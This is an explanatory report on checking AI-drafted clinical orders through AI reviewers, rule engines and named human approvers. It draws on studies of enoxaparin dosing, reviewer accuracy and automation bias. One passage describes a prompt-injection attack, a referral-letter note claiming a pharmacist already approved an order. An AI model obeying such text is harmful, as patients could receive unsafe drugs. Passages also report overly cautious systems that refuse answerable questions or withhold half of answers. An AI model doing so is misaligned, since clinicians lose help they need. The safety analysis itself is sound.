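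The voting rule determines how a panel of reviewers trades missed unsafe drafts against blocked safe ones. Suppose three reviewers each have the invented sensitivity and specificity above and err independently. If any one of them can block a draft, the panel misses 0.1% of unsafe drafts and stops about 1,400 safe ones. If two have to agree, it misses 2.8% of unsafe drafts and stops about 70 safe ones. The majority vote's low error rates depend on independence, which is an optimistic assumption for models that have learned from much of the same text.

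### Testing a reviewer against clinicians

The AI reviewer's sensitivity and specificity have to be measured against human judgement, usually that of several clinicians who don't know what the reviewer decided. Afrasyab's July 2026 study shows how difficult it is to get a reliable figure.

The study set out to test a prompt that told models to list the available and missing evidence before answering. Four models answered clinical questions, many with important details removed, using either this prompt or a standard one. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the evidence-listing prompt cut the rate of unsafe overconfidence from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 percentage points before rounding. With Sonnet judging the same answers, the drop was 13.1 points. Three physicians rated samples of the answers to determine which judge was more accurate.

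In a first sample of 120 answers, GPT-5.4-nano flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but it flagged 44% of the sample, while a majority of the physicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. A second sample of 90 concentrated on answers where GPT-5.4-nano and Sonnet disagreed. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings of this sample as unreliable. That physician rated 87.8% of the answers unsafe, up from 5.8% in the first sample, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90. The physician also marked no answers as cut off, while the other two marked 17 and 19. The other two agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. Including the excluded ratings would have made GPT-5.4-nano look much better than it was.

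Neither sample contained enough unsafe answers to measure sensitivity. Afrasyab therefore put together a third set of 72, choosing questions with missing information and prompts that pushed the models to commit to an answer. He did not use either judge's verdicts to choose them, since that would have biased the result. All three physicians rated this set, and none of their ratings had to be excluded.

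The physicians could judge 66 of the 72 answers. Although the set was built to contain unsafe answers, the majority found only six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100% with a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 100%. If one physician's objection is enough to make an answer unsafe, there are eight unsafe answers, and GPT-5.4-nano flagged seven. Its specificity was 55%, which means it wrongly flagged about 27 of the 60 safe answers. This estimate is more reliable than the sensitivity because it is based on more answers.

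Of the 200 unsafe drafts in the invented hospital, a reviewer would miss none at a sensitivity of 100% and 78 at 61%, and six cases are too few to distinguish between these sensitivities. By the same statistical method, a reviewer would have to catch all of 35 unsafe drafts for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%. If 2% of drafts are unsafe, clinicians would have to read about 1,750 randomly chosen drafts to find 35 unsafe ones. Test sets enriched with unsafe drafts require much less reading, but their unsafe drafts may be easier to spot than those on an ordinary ward.

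Sonnet had a specificity of 98% on the part of the third set it had scored, but that part contained only one unsafe answer, so its sensitivity is unknown. It is too early to call Sonnet the better reviewer, because a reviewer that rarely objects would also have a high specificity.

The judge in the study counted declining to answer as safe, even when the question was answerable. On 330 cases with complete information, the cautious prompt lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The share fell from 75% to 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by only 2 points for GPT-5.5. Another language model scored these diagnoses, and no clinician has confirmed them. Still, a hospital that tunes its drafting model to pass an overconfidence check could end up with drafts that are safe but useless.

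### When the reviewer checks a person

The best evidence from live care comes from systems in which an AI checks a clinician's decisions. In a layered system, the AI reviewer instead checks another model's draft.

At Penda, 57 clinicians had access to AI Consult in early 2025 and 49 did not. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures work out to treatment error rates of about 49% with the tool and about 57% without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, and several of its employees are among the authors.

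The physicians could rate only what was in the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The ratings were also noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

AI Consult's colours helped predict treatment errors. The physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where its last verdict on the treatment was red, compared with 33.6% where it was green. A third is still a high error rate for a verdict that means "no concerns". For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whether the colour was red, yellow or green.

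Part of the benefit depended on clinicians acting on the warnings. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many problems unresolved as those without it. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software recorded its verdicts without showing them. Clinicians also learned from the tool, and the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. A drafting model will not improve in this way unless someone changes its prompt or retrains it.

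A correct warning helps only if the clinician sees it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Red warnings did not display reliably at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In other cases the tool missed the problem. For example, it did not suggest a safer alternative when a clinician prescribed a medicine that is unsuitable in the first three months of pregnancy.

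The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues in the same network tested whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. It covered 103 clinicians. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. Treatment failure was rarer than expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Notes and treatment plans did improve with the tool.

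Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red warnings. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged as unjustified 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it. Because the experts reviewed only red warnings, this part of the trial cannot show how many errors the tool missed.

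Two smaller studies tested language models as assistants to pharmacists. In Ong and colleagues' study, six pharmacists looked for 91 errors planted in 40 fictional cases. Their accuracy was 61% with the assistant and 46% without it, but the difference between pharmacist alone, assistant alone and the two together was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Liu and colleagues nonetheless cite this study as showing a significant improvement. For dosing errors, the pharmacists were less accurate with the assistant (43%) than without it (52%).

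Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real past prescriptions, and their sensitivity rose from 55% without the model to 98% with it. The pharmacists used their own judgment on the model's flags. It wrongly flagged 15 prescriptions, but they wrongly rejected only five. They also seem to have dismissed one correct flag, since the model alone caught all 62 problems and the pharmacists with the model caught 61. Most of the problems were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis. The sample contained no significant drug interactions and no confirmed contraindications, so the study cannot show whether the model would catch either.

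These results don't carry over directly to a model that reviews another model. Human errors often come from haste or gaps in training, and a language model may notice them because it has different weaknesses. A drafting model's errors are more likely to be ones the reviewer would make too. The base rate of errors also differs. In the 2025 Penda study, the independent physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated, so a warning could easily be right.

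### Where the reviewer breaks

Any reviewer that checks a draft against the patient's record can miss plausible errors in the record itself. If an old letter wrongly states that the patient tolerated a full dose of enoxaparin last year, the draft will agree with the record, and the reviewer can quote the letter as support. Asking for evidence protects against claims the drafting model made up, but not against errors already in the record. The Mount Sinai experiments suggest that models accept such false statements too readily when they sound clinical.

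Shared misreadings are harder to notice because they look like agreement. Clegg and colleagues use the example of bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs permanently sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen, which can cause fatal lung damage in these patients. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both miss an old mention of bleomycin, their lists match and the score stays high. The cap for critical misses doesn't help, since it applies only if one of the models lists the drug. According to Clegg and colleagues, the only way to check for omissions so far is to compare the output with the source material by hand.

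An attacker can also write text for the reviewer, such as a note in a referral letter addressed to any checking software and claiming that a pharmacist has already approved the order. The drafting model could copy this note into its draft, where the reviewer would read it even without receiving the letter. Lee and colleagues tested prompt injection on models that gave advice rather than models that reviewed it, but reviewers process text in the same way. Restricting the verdict to "pass" or "block" doesn't solve this, because the injected text can still influence which one the model picks.

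A change of model version can shift the reviewer's threshold without causing a visible fault. Penda built AI Consult so that staff could easily swap the underlying model, which helps when a better one comes out. But the two judges in Afrasyab's study applied the same written criteria and differed on a third of the answers. A sudden change in the share of blocked drafts is a warning sign that is easy to monitor, but determining whether the new threshold is better or worse requires rerunning the fixed test cases, which must include enough unsafe drafts.

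### What speaks for using one

Human checking has its own problems, most obviously volume. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes workloads of hundreds to thousands of prescriptions a day in China, where pharmacists must review every prescription before dispensing, and the uneven standards that result. AI Consult handled more than 8,000 calls a day during the Penda study, and in the randomised trial the model cost about four US cents per patient. A model also doesn't get tired during a shift, although it can still make mistakes.

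Liu's pharmacists took an average of 2.33 minutes to review a prescription without help. At that rate, pharmacists in the invented hospital would need about 388 hours to check all 10,000 drafts, but only about 26 hours to check the 670 that the reviewer stopped. If they checked only those 670, they would not see the 20 unsafe drafts that the reviewer passed.

Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on how closely people check the drafts that pass. A mediocre reviewer can still help if the approver reads every draft anyway and treats a block as a reason to look harder. But if nobody looks closely at drafts that pass, the reviewer's sensitivity becomes critical, and sensitivity is the measure with the least evidence. So far the evidence supports using AI reviewers to direct a clinician's attention, but not to clear drafts on their own.

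The strongest reason to include an AI reviewer is to check free text, such as the letter that mentions the bleeding ulcer. The enoxaparin dose is different because ordinary software can check it consistently against the patient's kidney function, using a published formula.

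## The deterministic rule engine

A rule has three parts: the facts it reads, a condition and an action. For the enoxaparin draft, the facts are the patient's age, sex, weight and creatinine, plus the drug, purpose, dose and interval, each in its own field. The condition compares the facts with a limit, and the action is the verdict if the condition holds.

### The enoxaparin rule, step by step

The kidneys help clear enoxaparin from the blood, so a dose that suits most patients can build up in someone whose kidneys work poorly. To allow for this, prescribers estimate the creatinine clearance, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The usual estimate for drug dosing is the Cockcroft-Gault formula, in which the factor 0.85 applies only to women:

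Clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

For the 78-year-old, this gives:

(140 − 78) × 52 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.6) = 23.8 mL/min

The US label for enoxaparin sets the limit at 30 mL/min. Above it, a standard dose for treating a clot is 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, which is how the model arrived at 50 mg for a woman of 52 kg. Below it, the label recommends 1 mg/kg once a day, so the draft would give her about twice the recommended daily amount.

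The rule blocks the draft if the drug is enoxaparin, the purpose is to treat a clot, the clearance is below 30 mL/min and the interval is shorter than 24 hours. The block should come with the calculated clearance and the once-daily dose, because the patient still needs treatment for her clot today. The software should not quietly change the order itself, since a clinician may prefer a different anticoagulant when kidney function is this poor.

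If the creatinine is missing, the software can't calculate anything and has to escalate. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends an explicit "failed" status and human review whenever the software cannot repair missing, contradictory or out-of-date results.

Missing measurements are easy to mishandle. The wound-care software in *Medi-Gemma* replaces them with 0.0 so that its dashboards can display them. An unmeasured wound then has an area of zero, and a rule that reads this field could treat the wound as healed.

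### What the guarantee covers

The engine always gives the same verdict for the same facts, so it is easy to test. A pharmacist can write a hundred patient cases, each with the verdict it should get, and rerun them after every change to the software.

The guarantee doesn't cover the facts entered into the formula. Suppose the software picks up last month's creatinine of 1.2 instead of today's 1.6. The formula then gives 31.7 mL/min, and the draft passes. An old weight of 66 kg would have the same effect. The result can be wrong even when the facts are correct, because the formula assumes stable creatinine. If her kidneys began to fail yesterday, her creatinine is still rising, and her true clearance is lower than 23.8 mL/min.

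The guarantee also doesn't mean that a rule exists for the case. The enoxaparin rule doesn't check for the bleeding ulcer in last month's letter, so a once-daily order would pass it. If no other rule covers ulcers, the engine returns the same "pass" as it would for a patient without one. Showing the verdict with a list of the rules that ran helps a little, since a careful reader can then notice what is missing.

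Rules also go out of date, so each one needs a source, a review date and an owner.

### When a language model supplies the facts

The rule engine can read age and creatinine from structured fields, but many other facts exist only in free text, and a language model usually has to extract them. Lu and colleagues' poor results on lung cancer staging showed how error-prone this step can be. Accuracy also depends on workload. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. When one agent handled the whole batch, its accuracy fell from 73.1% on the smallest batches to 16.6% on the largest. When a coordinator gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%, which is better but still an unreliable basis for a dosing rule.

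Mental-health chatbots show this dependence most clearly. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a rule engine that checks a chatbot's reply before the user receives it. The engine's structure applies to clinical decision support too, but the rates don't, because these chatbots talk to the public rather than to clinicians.

Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided on the four checks. If a message signals a crisis or self-harm, the reply must contain a crisis resource, such as the US hotline 988. If the problem is at least moderately severe, the reply must refer the person to a professional. The reply must never give dosing instructions for a drug it names. If the context is self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or give a numeric target.

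The rule engine uses sixteen facts about the message and the reply. The team used a solver, a program that proves statements about logical formulas, to confirm seven properties of the rules, and separately checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This is far more checking than most hospital rules get. But fifteen of the sixteen facts come from a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The other, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, comes from an exact text search.

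Lyu and colleagues then gave the same model the same rules and had it judge the conversations directly. The engine and the judge reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations (35%). Of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource, the judge marked 55 as needing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it identified one in 54. So the model could detect the resource but did not apply the rule correctly. The engine cannot make this error because it uses a text search to check for resources.

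On other measures the judge did better. Among 81 messages that clinicians labeled as not violating the crisis check, the engine raised a false alarm on 39 and the judge on 23. Each missed two of 13 real violations, which is too few to compare. In a sample of 50 harmless conversations, the engine blocked 22 and the judge 4. The engine was also no more consistent than the judge. With more randomness in the model's answers, the engine's outcome changed between runs in 37 of 294 conversations, compared with 30 for the judge.

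The team tested the engine on 500 borderline health prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless. After a revision of the rules, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Unexpectedly, most of the increase came from rewording the questions that the model answered when it extracted the facts. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome in 500. A narrower definition of acute distress led the model to answer "undetermined" on 56 prompts, and the engine blocked all 56 because it treats anything undetermined as the more dangerous possibility.

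The alternatives to that default have serious drawbacks. If the engine had treated undetermined facts as absent, it would have blocked 24 of the 500 replies, but it could have missed a real crisis whenever the model was unsure. If it had sent every conversation with an undetermined fact to a person, it would have sent 431 of the 500. With the default in place, only 56 replies passed unchanged, and most of the rest went out with a referral added. The researchers say that the system isn't ready for users.

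They do claim that someone can find the cause of a bad verdict, because each verdict comes with the rule and the facts behind it. Their diagnosis of the extra blocks is good evidence for this. An AI judge's verdict comes with nothing similar to inspect.

### Rules outside the model and rules in a prompt

Some systems described as deterministic have no rule engine. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) presents AnemiaCare HD, a GPT-based assistant that recommends doses of intravenous iron and of a drug that stimulates red blood cell production for dialysis patients with anaemia. The team wrote the hospital's protocol into the model's prompt.

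With a loosely worded prompt, the model followed the protocol in 96 of 300 simulated cases (32%). Some of its errors were dangerous, such as recommending more iron for patients who already had too much. The team then wrote out the rules in detail, required six inputs in a fixed order, restricted the output to a template and turned off random variation. On another 300 simulated cases, the model followed the protocol every time.

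This is a big improvement, and it shows that vague prompts are a bad idea. But a model with the rule in its prompt could still generate a verdict that breaks the rule, whereas a rule engine always follows the rule because it computes the verdict from it. A perfect score on 300 cases is still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. Hospital records may also be less tidy than the simulated inputs, and a new model version could respond differently to the same prompt.

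Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary rule engine could apply their rules, but they argue that the language model adds explanations, collects missing inputs through dialogue, and makes the system easier to extend to other areas of medicine. Lu and colleagues' system shows that a hospital can get most of these benefits without letting the model decide.

Turning a protocol into software also forces people to notice its gaps. The published AnemiaCare rules depend on two measures of iron, transferrin saturation and ferritin. One rule covers a saturation below 20% with a ferritin below 200 ng/mL, and another covers a saturation of 20 to 29% with a ferritin of 200 to 800 ng/mL, but no rule covers a saturation of 18% with a ferritin of 300 ng/mL. A rule engine would find no match and could send the patient to a clinician. A prompted model sends the patient to a clinician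 only if it follows the instruction to stop when no rule applies.

The paper gives two versions of one rule. After a rapid rise in haemoglobin, one version restarts the stimulating drug at a dose 25% lower, and the other at a dose 25 to 50% lower. The team would have had to choose one version to write the rule as program code.

### How a failure becomes a rule

Developers can't foresee every rule, so they write many of them only after the system makes a mistake. There are examples in the published failure log of a prototype that drafts care plans for pharmacists. The prototype passes each case through six AI agents, and its developers ran it on invented patients in February and March 2026.

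One invented patient had severe kidney disease and took digoxin, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. The prototype searched its library for guidance on digoxin in kidney disease and found nothing, although the library contained the dosing tables. The search ranked passages by similarity in meaning to the query, and the tables ranked too low to be returned.

The developers wrote a rule outside the prompt instead of adding a line that asked the model to search more carefully. If the patient takes digoxin or warfarin and the record contains a worrying finding, the software checks whether certain named documents are among the search results and fetches any that are missing.

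A second digoxin failure led to a stricter rule. A patient had too much digoxin in the blood and symptoms of poisoning, but the prototype rated the case as routine because its urgency rating depended entirely on one AI agent. Now a high digoxin level with typical symptoms of poisoning makes a case urgent, regardless of the agent's output. The agent can still raise the urgency but can no longer lower it below the level set by the rule.

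A rule can still fail to run after it has been written, as other entries in the log show. The developers had written code to compute each patient's age but forgot to connect it to the agents, so the agents kept working out the age themselves and gave the same patient's age as 85 in one run and 86 in the next. A check for a dangerous interaction between warfarin and a common antibiotic was lost when someone reorganised the code. A permanent test case for each rule would reveal both kinds of mistake.

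The log also shows how slowly coverage grows. It lists 31 problems, 21 of them closed, but the drug-specific safety rules still cover only digoxin and warfarin. The developers mostly confirmed their fixes on four invented patients, the same ones that had exposed many of the problems. These tests show that the old failures won't recur on those patients, but they provide little evidence about how the engine will handle others.

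### Overrides

Each new rule can also trigger alerts that interrupt clinicians. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that US prescribers overrode about 53% of drug alerts. They overrode 78% of alerts about kidney function, the kind that would appear for the enoxaparin draft, and reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. For allergy alerts, reviewers considered 92% of overrides appropriate, which suggests that most of the overridden alerts were not worth showing. These figures are more than ten years old and come from outpatient care, so a hospital should measure its own rates.

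The two results need different fixes. An allergy rule that fires on harmless cases needs a narrower condition. A kidney rule that clinicians wrongly dismiss may need to be a hard stop, which nobody can click away, rather than a soft stop. A hard stop on enoxaparin would have to let a senior clinician release the order, because the rule can be wrong about an individual patient and delaying an anticoagulant can be fatal.

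Alerts also work differently when a model writes the draft. The prescribers in the 2014 study were overriding alerts about their own decisions. In a layered system, the software can send a blocked draft back to the model for correction before any clinician sees it, so some alerts need not interrupt anyone.

### Five gates around five models

A team at Duke University tested that kind of automatic correction in August 2026. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a preprint, put 15 fixed rules around five language models. The rules form five groups, or gates, which run one after the other:

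| Gate | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Format | The answer comes with a complete "safety card", a form with seven fields such as type of action, confidence and missing information |
| Authority | An answer to a patient contains no treatment recommendation or diagnosis, and the text matches the type of action on the card |
| Completeness | The model doesn't recommend treatment if the card lists missing information |
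| Tools | The patient identifier in any record lookup matches the open session |
| Consistency | Removing information from a case doesn't make the answer more specific |

The model fills in the card itself, so many of the rules check only the model's own description of its answer. If the model wrongly records that nothing is missing, the answer passes the completeness gate. No gate compares a dose with the patient's kidney function.

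A wrong patient identifier blocks the answer at once. After most other violations, the software prompts the model with the rule it broke and has it generate a new answer, at most twice, before escalating. The team also tested a simpler version that blocked every answer with a violation, without attempting repair, and a version with more structured repair instructions.

The five models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Meditron 7B, Gemma 4 E4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each answered 200 synthetic scenarios and 200 derived from real hospital records. Without the gates, the share of answers that broke a rule ranged from 6.5% for Gemma 4 on the synthetic set to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 on the hospital set.

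With the gates on, violation rates depended on what happened to the answers that failed. In the "handoff-on" runs, a fixed message advising the user to consult a healthcare provider replaced every blocked or escalated answer. Wu and colleagues report violation rates of at most 6% for all five models, and the highest value in their tables is 4.0%. In the "handoff-off" runs, the original answer counted as delivered. With the best configuration for each model, the share of answers that broke a rule then ranged from 0% (Sonnet) to about 50% (Qwen). Qwen's rate reached 82% when the gates only detected violations without repairing them.

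The low violation rates with a handoff are less impressive than they look, because the rate measures whether the delivered text obeys the system's own rules, and the system replaces text that breaks them with a sentence that breaks none. With structured repair on the synthetic set, 98.5% of Sonnet's answers reached the user, but only 51.5% of Qwen's did. No clinician took part in these runs. In a hospital, staff would have to handle the cases whose answers were withheld, which is about half of them with Qwen.

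The team attributes the differences between models to how often repairs succeed, and reports that ranking the models by repair success matches ranking them by remaining violations. Their tables don't fully support this. On the synthetic set, 21 of Llama 8B's 22 repairs succeeded, yet 34.5% of its answers still broke a rule without the handoff. Meditron's figure was 13%, though only 44% of its repairs succeeded. The likely reason is that the gates blocked 69 of Llama's 200 answers outright, so these never went to repair. Only a wrong patient identifier has this effect, so Llama seems to have given one in about a third of the scenarios. A simple comparison of two identifiers therefore stopped more of Llama's answers than the repair loop handled.

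The gates also kept the violation rate close to zero when the underlying model got worse. After the team trained Llama 8B further on 1,920 safety examples, its violation rate without the gates rose by 13 to 38 percentage points, mainly because it no longer filled in the card properly. Adding 400 examples of correctly completed cards to the training data fixed the problem.

For a larger test, the team built 2,935 scenarios from 645 patient encounters at Emory, Grady Memorial and the University of Colorado. Without the gates, Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of the scenarios. With repair but no handoff, the rate was 2.4%. With both, it was 0.0%, and 98% of the answers reached the user. The rate stayed at 0.0% when the researchers removed important data from the scenarios or added text in which a clinician pressed the model to override its caution. The smaller Llama 8B also had a rate of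 0.0%, but only about 36% of its answers reached the user.

The team had also trained a "critic" to predict which answers were risky and route them before repair. It scored 0.632 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, below the target of 0.70, and it provided no benefit beyond the rules. The critic was a simple statistical classifier, so its failure isn't evidence against using a language model as a reviewer.

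On HealthBench Hard, a separate set of 1,000 difficult conversations written by physicians, the gates again brought Llama 8B's violation rate to 0.0%. But its quality scores were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of a maximum of 1, so answers that broke no rules could still be nearly useless.

### What one physician found

Obeying the rules is not the same as being medically right, and the preprint includes a small test of the difference. An emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs from the three-hospital scenarios, 30 that the gates had allowed and 20 that they had intercepted, without knowing which were which.

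The physician rated 5 of the 30 allowed answers (17%, 95% confidence interval 7% to 34%) as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread lab result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. All five had passed every rule. If the 30 were typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,880 answers that reached the user would be potentially harmful, although the test's official violation rate was zero. One physician's ratings of 30 answers can't support a precise estimate, and physicians often disagree on such ratings. But even the low end of the interval would mean about 200 potentially harmful answers.

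The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as harmful and all of them as lacking critical information. These ratings were inevitable because the physician saw only the replacement message. The pilot therefore cannot show how many of the blocked answers were unsafe.

### Should rules be the anchor of trust?

Zabolotnii and colleagues, all affiliated with the company healthPrecision, argue that clinical AI should be built around a deterministic core, which they call a "trust anchor". They concede that this may seem old-fashioned in the age of large models. But they argue that fixed rules, unlike a language model, behave the same way every time, can be inspected, and change only when the hospital chooses.

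The other studies support much of the argument. Lyu and colleagues could trace a jump in blocked replies to one reworded question. At Duke, the gates kept working when further training damaged the underlying model. Rules also tend to fail for different reasons than an AI reviewer does, at least when the facts they use don't come from the same model.

In the Duke pilot, one physician judged that a sixth of the answers that passed the rules could have hurt someone. This is evidence against taking "anchor" to mean that a draft can be trusted once it has passed the rules.

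There are two good arguments in defense of the anchor. First, Zabolotnii and colleagues propose a different arrangement from Duke's. Their rules supply the clinical logic and the AI assistant checks the output against the patient's context, whereas at Duke the model supplied the clinical reasoning and the rules checked its form. Second, the Duke rules contained very little medical knowledge. A rule that compares doses with kidney function, like the one for enoxaparin, would catch errors that none of the five gates was built to catch.

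More medical rules would probably have helped catch the unsuitable drug. The missed neurological problem is harder to catch with rules, but it may be possible. The pharmacists' prototype has a rule for one such case. If a patient on an anticoagulant has fallen and has neurological symptoms, the output must mention bleeding in the brain. The developers wrote this rule after the model left out that possibility on some runs. The rule only checks for certain words, so a draft that mentions a brain haemorrhage but wrongly dismisses it would pass.

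The rule engine can therefore be relied on to catch only errors that someone has already described in a rule, and only when the facts it uses are correct. The approver's screen should label a passing draft "no rule violated" rather than "safe". In the example, the model can respond to the block by drafting enoxaparin 50 mg once a day, which the dosing rule will pass. A clinician must still decide whether a woman with a recent bleeding ulcer should have the drug at all.

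## The named human approver

Requiring a named approver is stricter than requiring "a human in the loop", which can mean a consultant who examined the patient that morning or a doctor who has never met her and is clearing a queue at the end of a shift. With a named approver, the hospital decides in advance which clinicians may accept or refuse a given kind of draft, and the software records each decision and who made it.

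The AI reviewer has objected to the 78-year-old's once-daily order because of her ulcer, so the order now needs such a decision. Either a bleed or an untreated clot could kill her, and no rule settles which risk is greater for her today.

### What naming a person adds

A name tells colleagues whom to ask about the decision. A shared ward login can't do that, so every approver needs a personal account.

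The approver also has to be competent to make the specific decision. A newly qualified doctor may be able to approve a routine painkiller but not an anticoagulant for someone with a recent ulcer. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that hospitals rate each task by its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Fixed rules would then use these ratings to determine who may act on the output, who must supervise or sign, and when a second reviewer is necessary.

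Authority to refuse means that a refusal stops the order. Refusing also has to be practical. If approving takes one click while refusing takes a written justification and a phone call to a senior colleague, most people will approve when they are tired.

Approvers need enough time to read the draft, but they also need a deadline, because a patient with a clot can't wait until the end of a ward round. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* deals with software that manages care over longer periods, but its handover procedure would work here too. A designated reviewer has to respond within a window that depends on the clinical situation, and silence never counts as approval. If the reviewer doesn't confirm receipt, the case goes to a backup, and the software's permissions stay restricted in the meantime.

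Finally, the record has to show what the approver saw as well as what they approved. For the enoxaparin order, that would include the draft, the weight and creatinine with their dates, both verdicts, the documents the approver opened, and the reason for going ahead despite the ulcer. Software can log that a letter was open on the screen but not that anyone read it. The hospital can still use the record to check whether the letter appeared at all. If it didn't, the hospital has to repair the software, but if the approver overlooked it, a software repair may not help.

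### Accountability and detection

All of this establishes who must answer for the decision, but it doesn't ensure that they will notice an error. Having to sign may make some clinicians read more carefully, but it doesn't give them information missing from the letter, such as an ulcer.

Hospitals and vendors have an incentive to confuse the two, because the blame shifts to whoever signs. Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds* reports on a white paper from the University of York's Center for Assuring Autonomy and two partner organisations. The white paper warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", people who bear all the legal responsibility for a decision even when the AI system behind it was flawed.

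The American Medical Association has proposed a fairer, though nonbinding, way to divide responsibility. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the association wants each participant's accountability to depend on their authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a hospital that allows its approvers thirty seconds per draft would share the blame for whatever they miss.

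### Five levels of autonomy

Whether approval is needed depends on what the software is allowed to do by itself. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divides clinical software into five levels. The examples in the table apply these levels to enoxaparin.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
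| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the dosing section of the drug label |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software suggests 50 mg once a day, and the clinician writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the order and releases it once a clinician confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software adjusts the dose within preset limits without asking each time |
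| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the patient's anticoagulation for weeks and revises its own plan |

A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so the same product can be at A1 for diagnoses and A2 for repeat prescriptions. The level depends mainly on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises each case.

Two of the boundaries matter for approvals. The first is between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. From that point on, Liu and Liu require a person to give explicit, informed and case-specific authorisation before release. The second is between A2 and A3, where the software gains permission to act without a person authorising that case at that time.

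To remain at A2, then, an approval must be specific to the patient's order and come before the order takes effect. A doctor who signs forty orders with one click has not given forty case-specific approvals. A standing instruction to release every enoxaparin order that passes the rules is delegation, even if the hospital calls it approval. Signing the next morning, after the order has taken effect, is also delegation.

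The requirement that approval be "informed" is harder to enforce. A clinician who clicks "approve" on every order without reading any satisfies every condition that software can check. The hospital will then document the system as A2 while it operates close to A3, without the limits and evidence that a hospital would want before delegating on purpose. Liu and Liu propose controls for effective human review and a safety case that ties the software's authority to evidence. They illustrate the scheme with documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and acknowledge that someone still has to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same system.

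### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Clinicians deferred to computers long before language models existed. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

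Experience helps human approvers catch wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

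A randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, examined whether physicians trained in the weaknesses of AI are still misled by its errors. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

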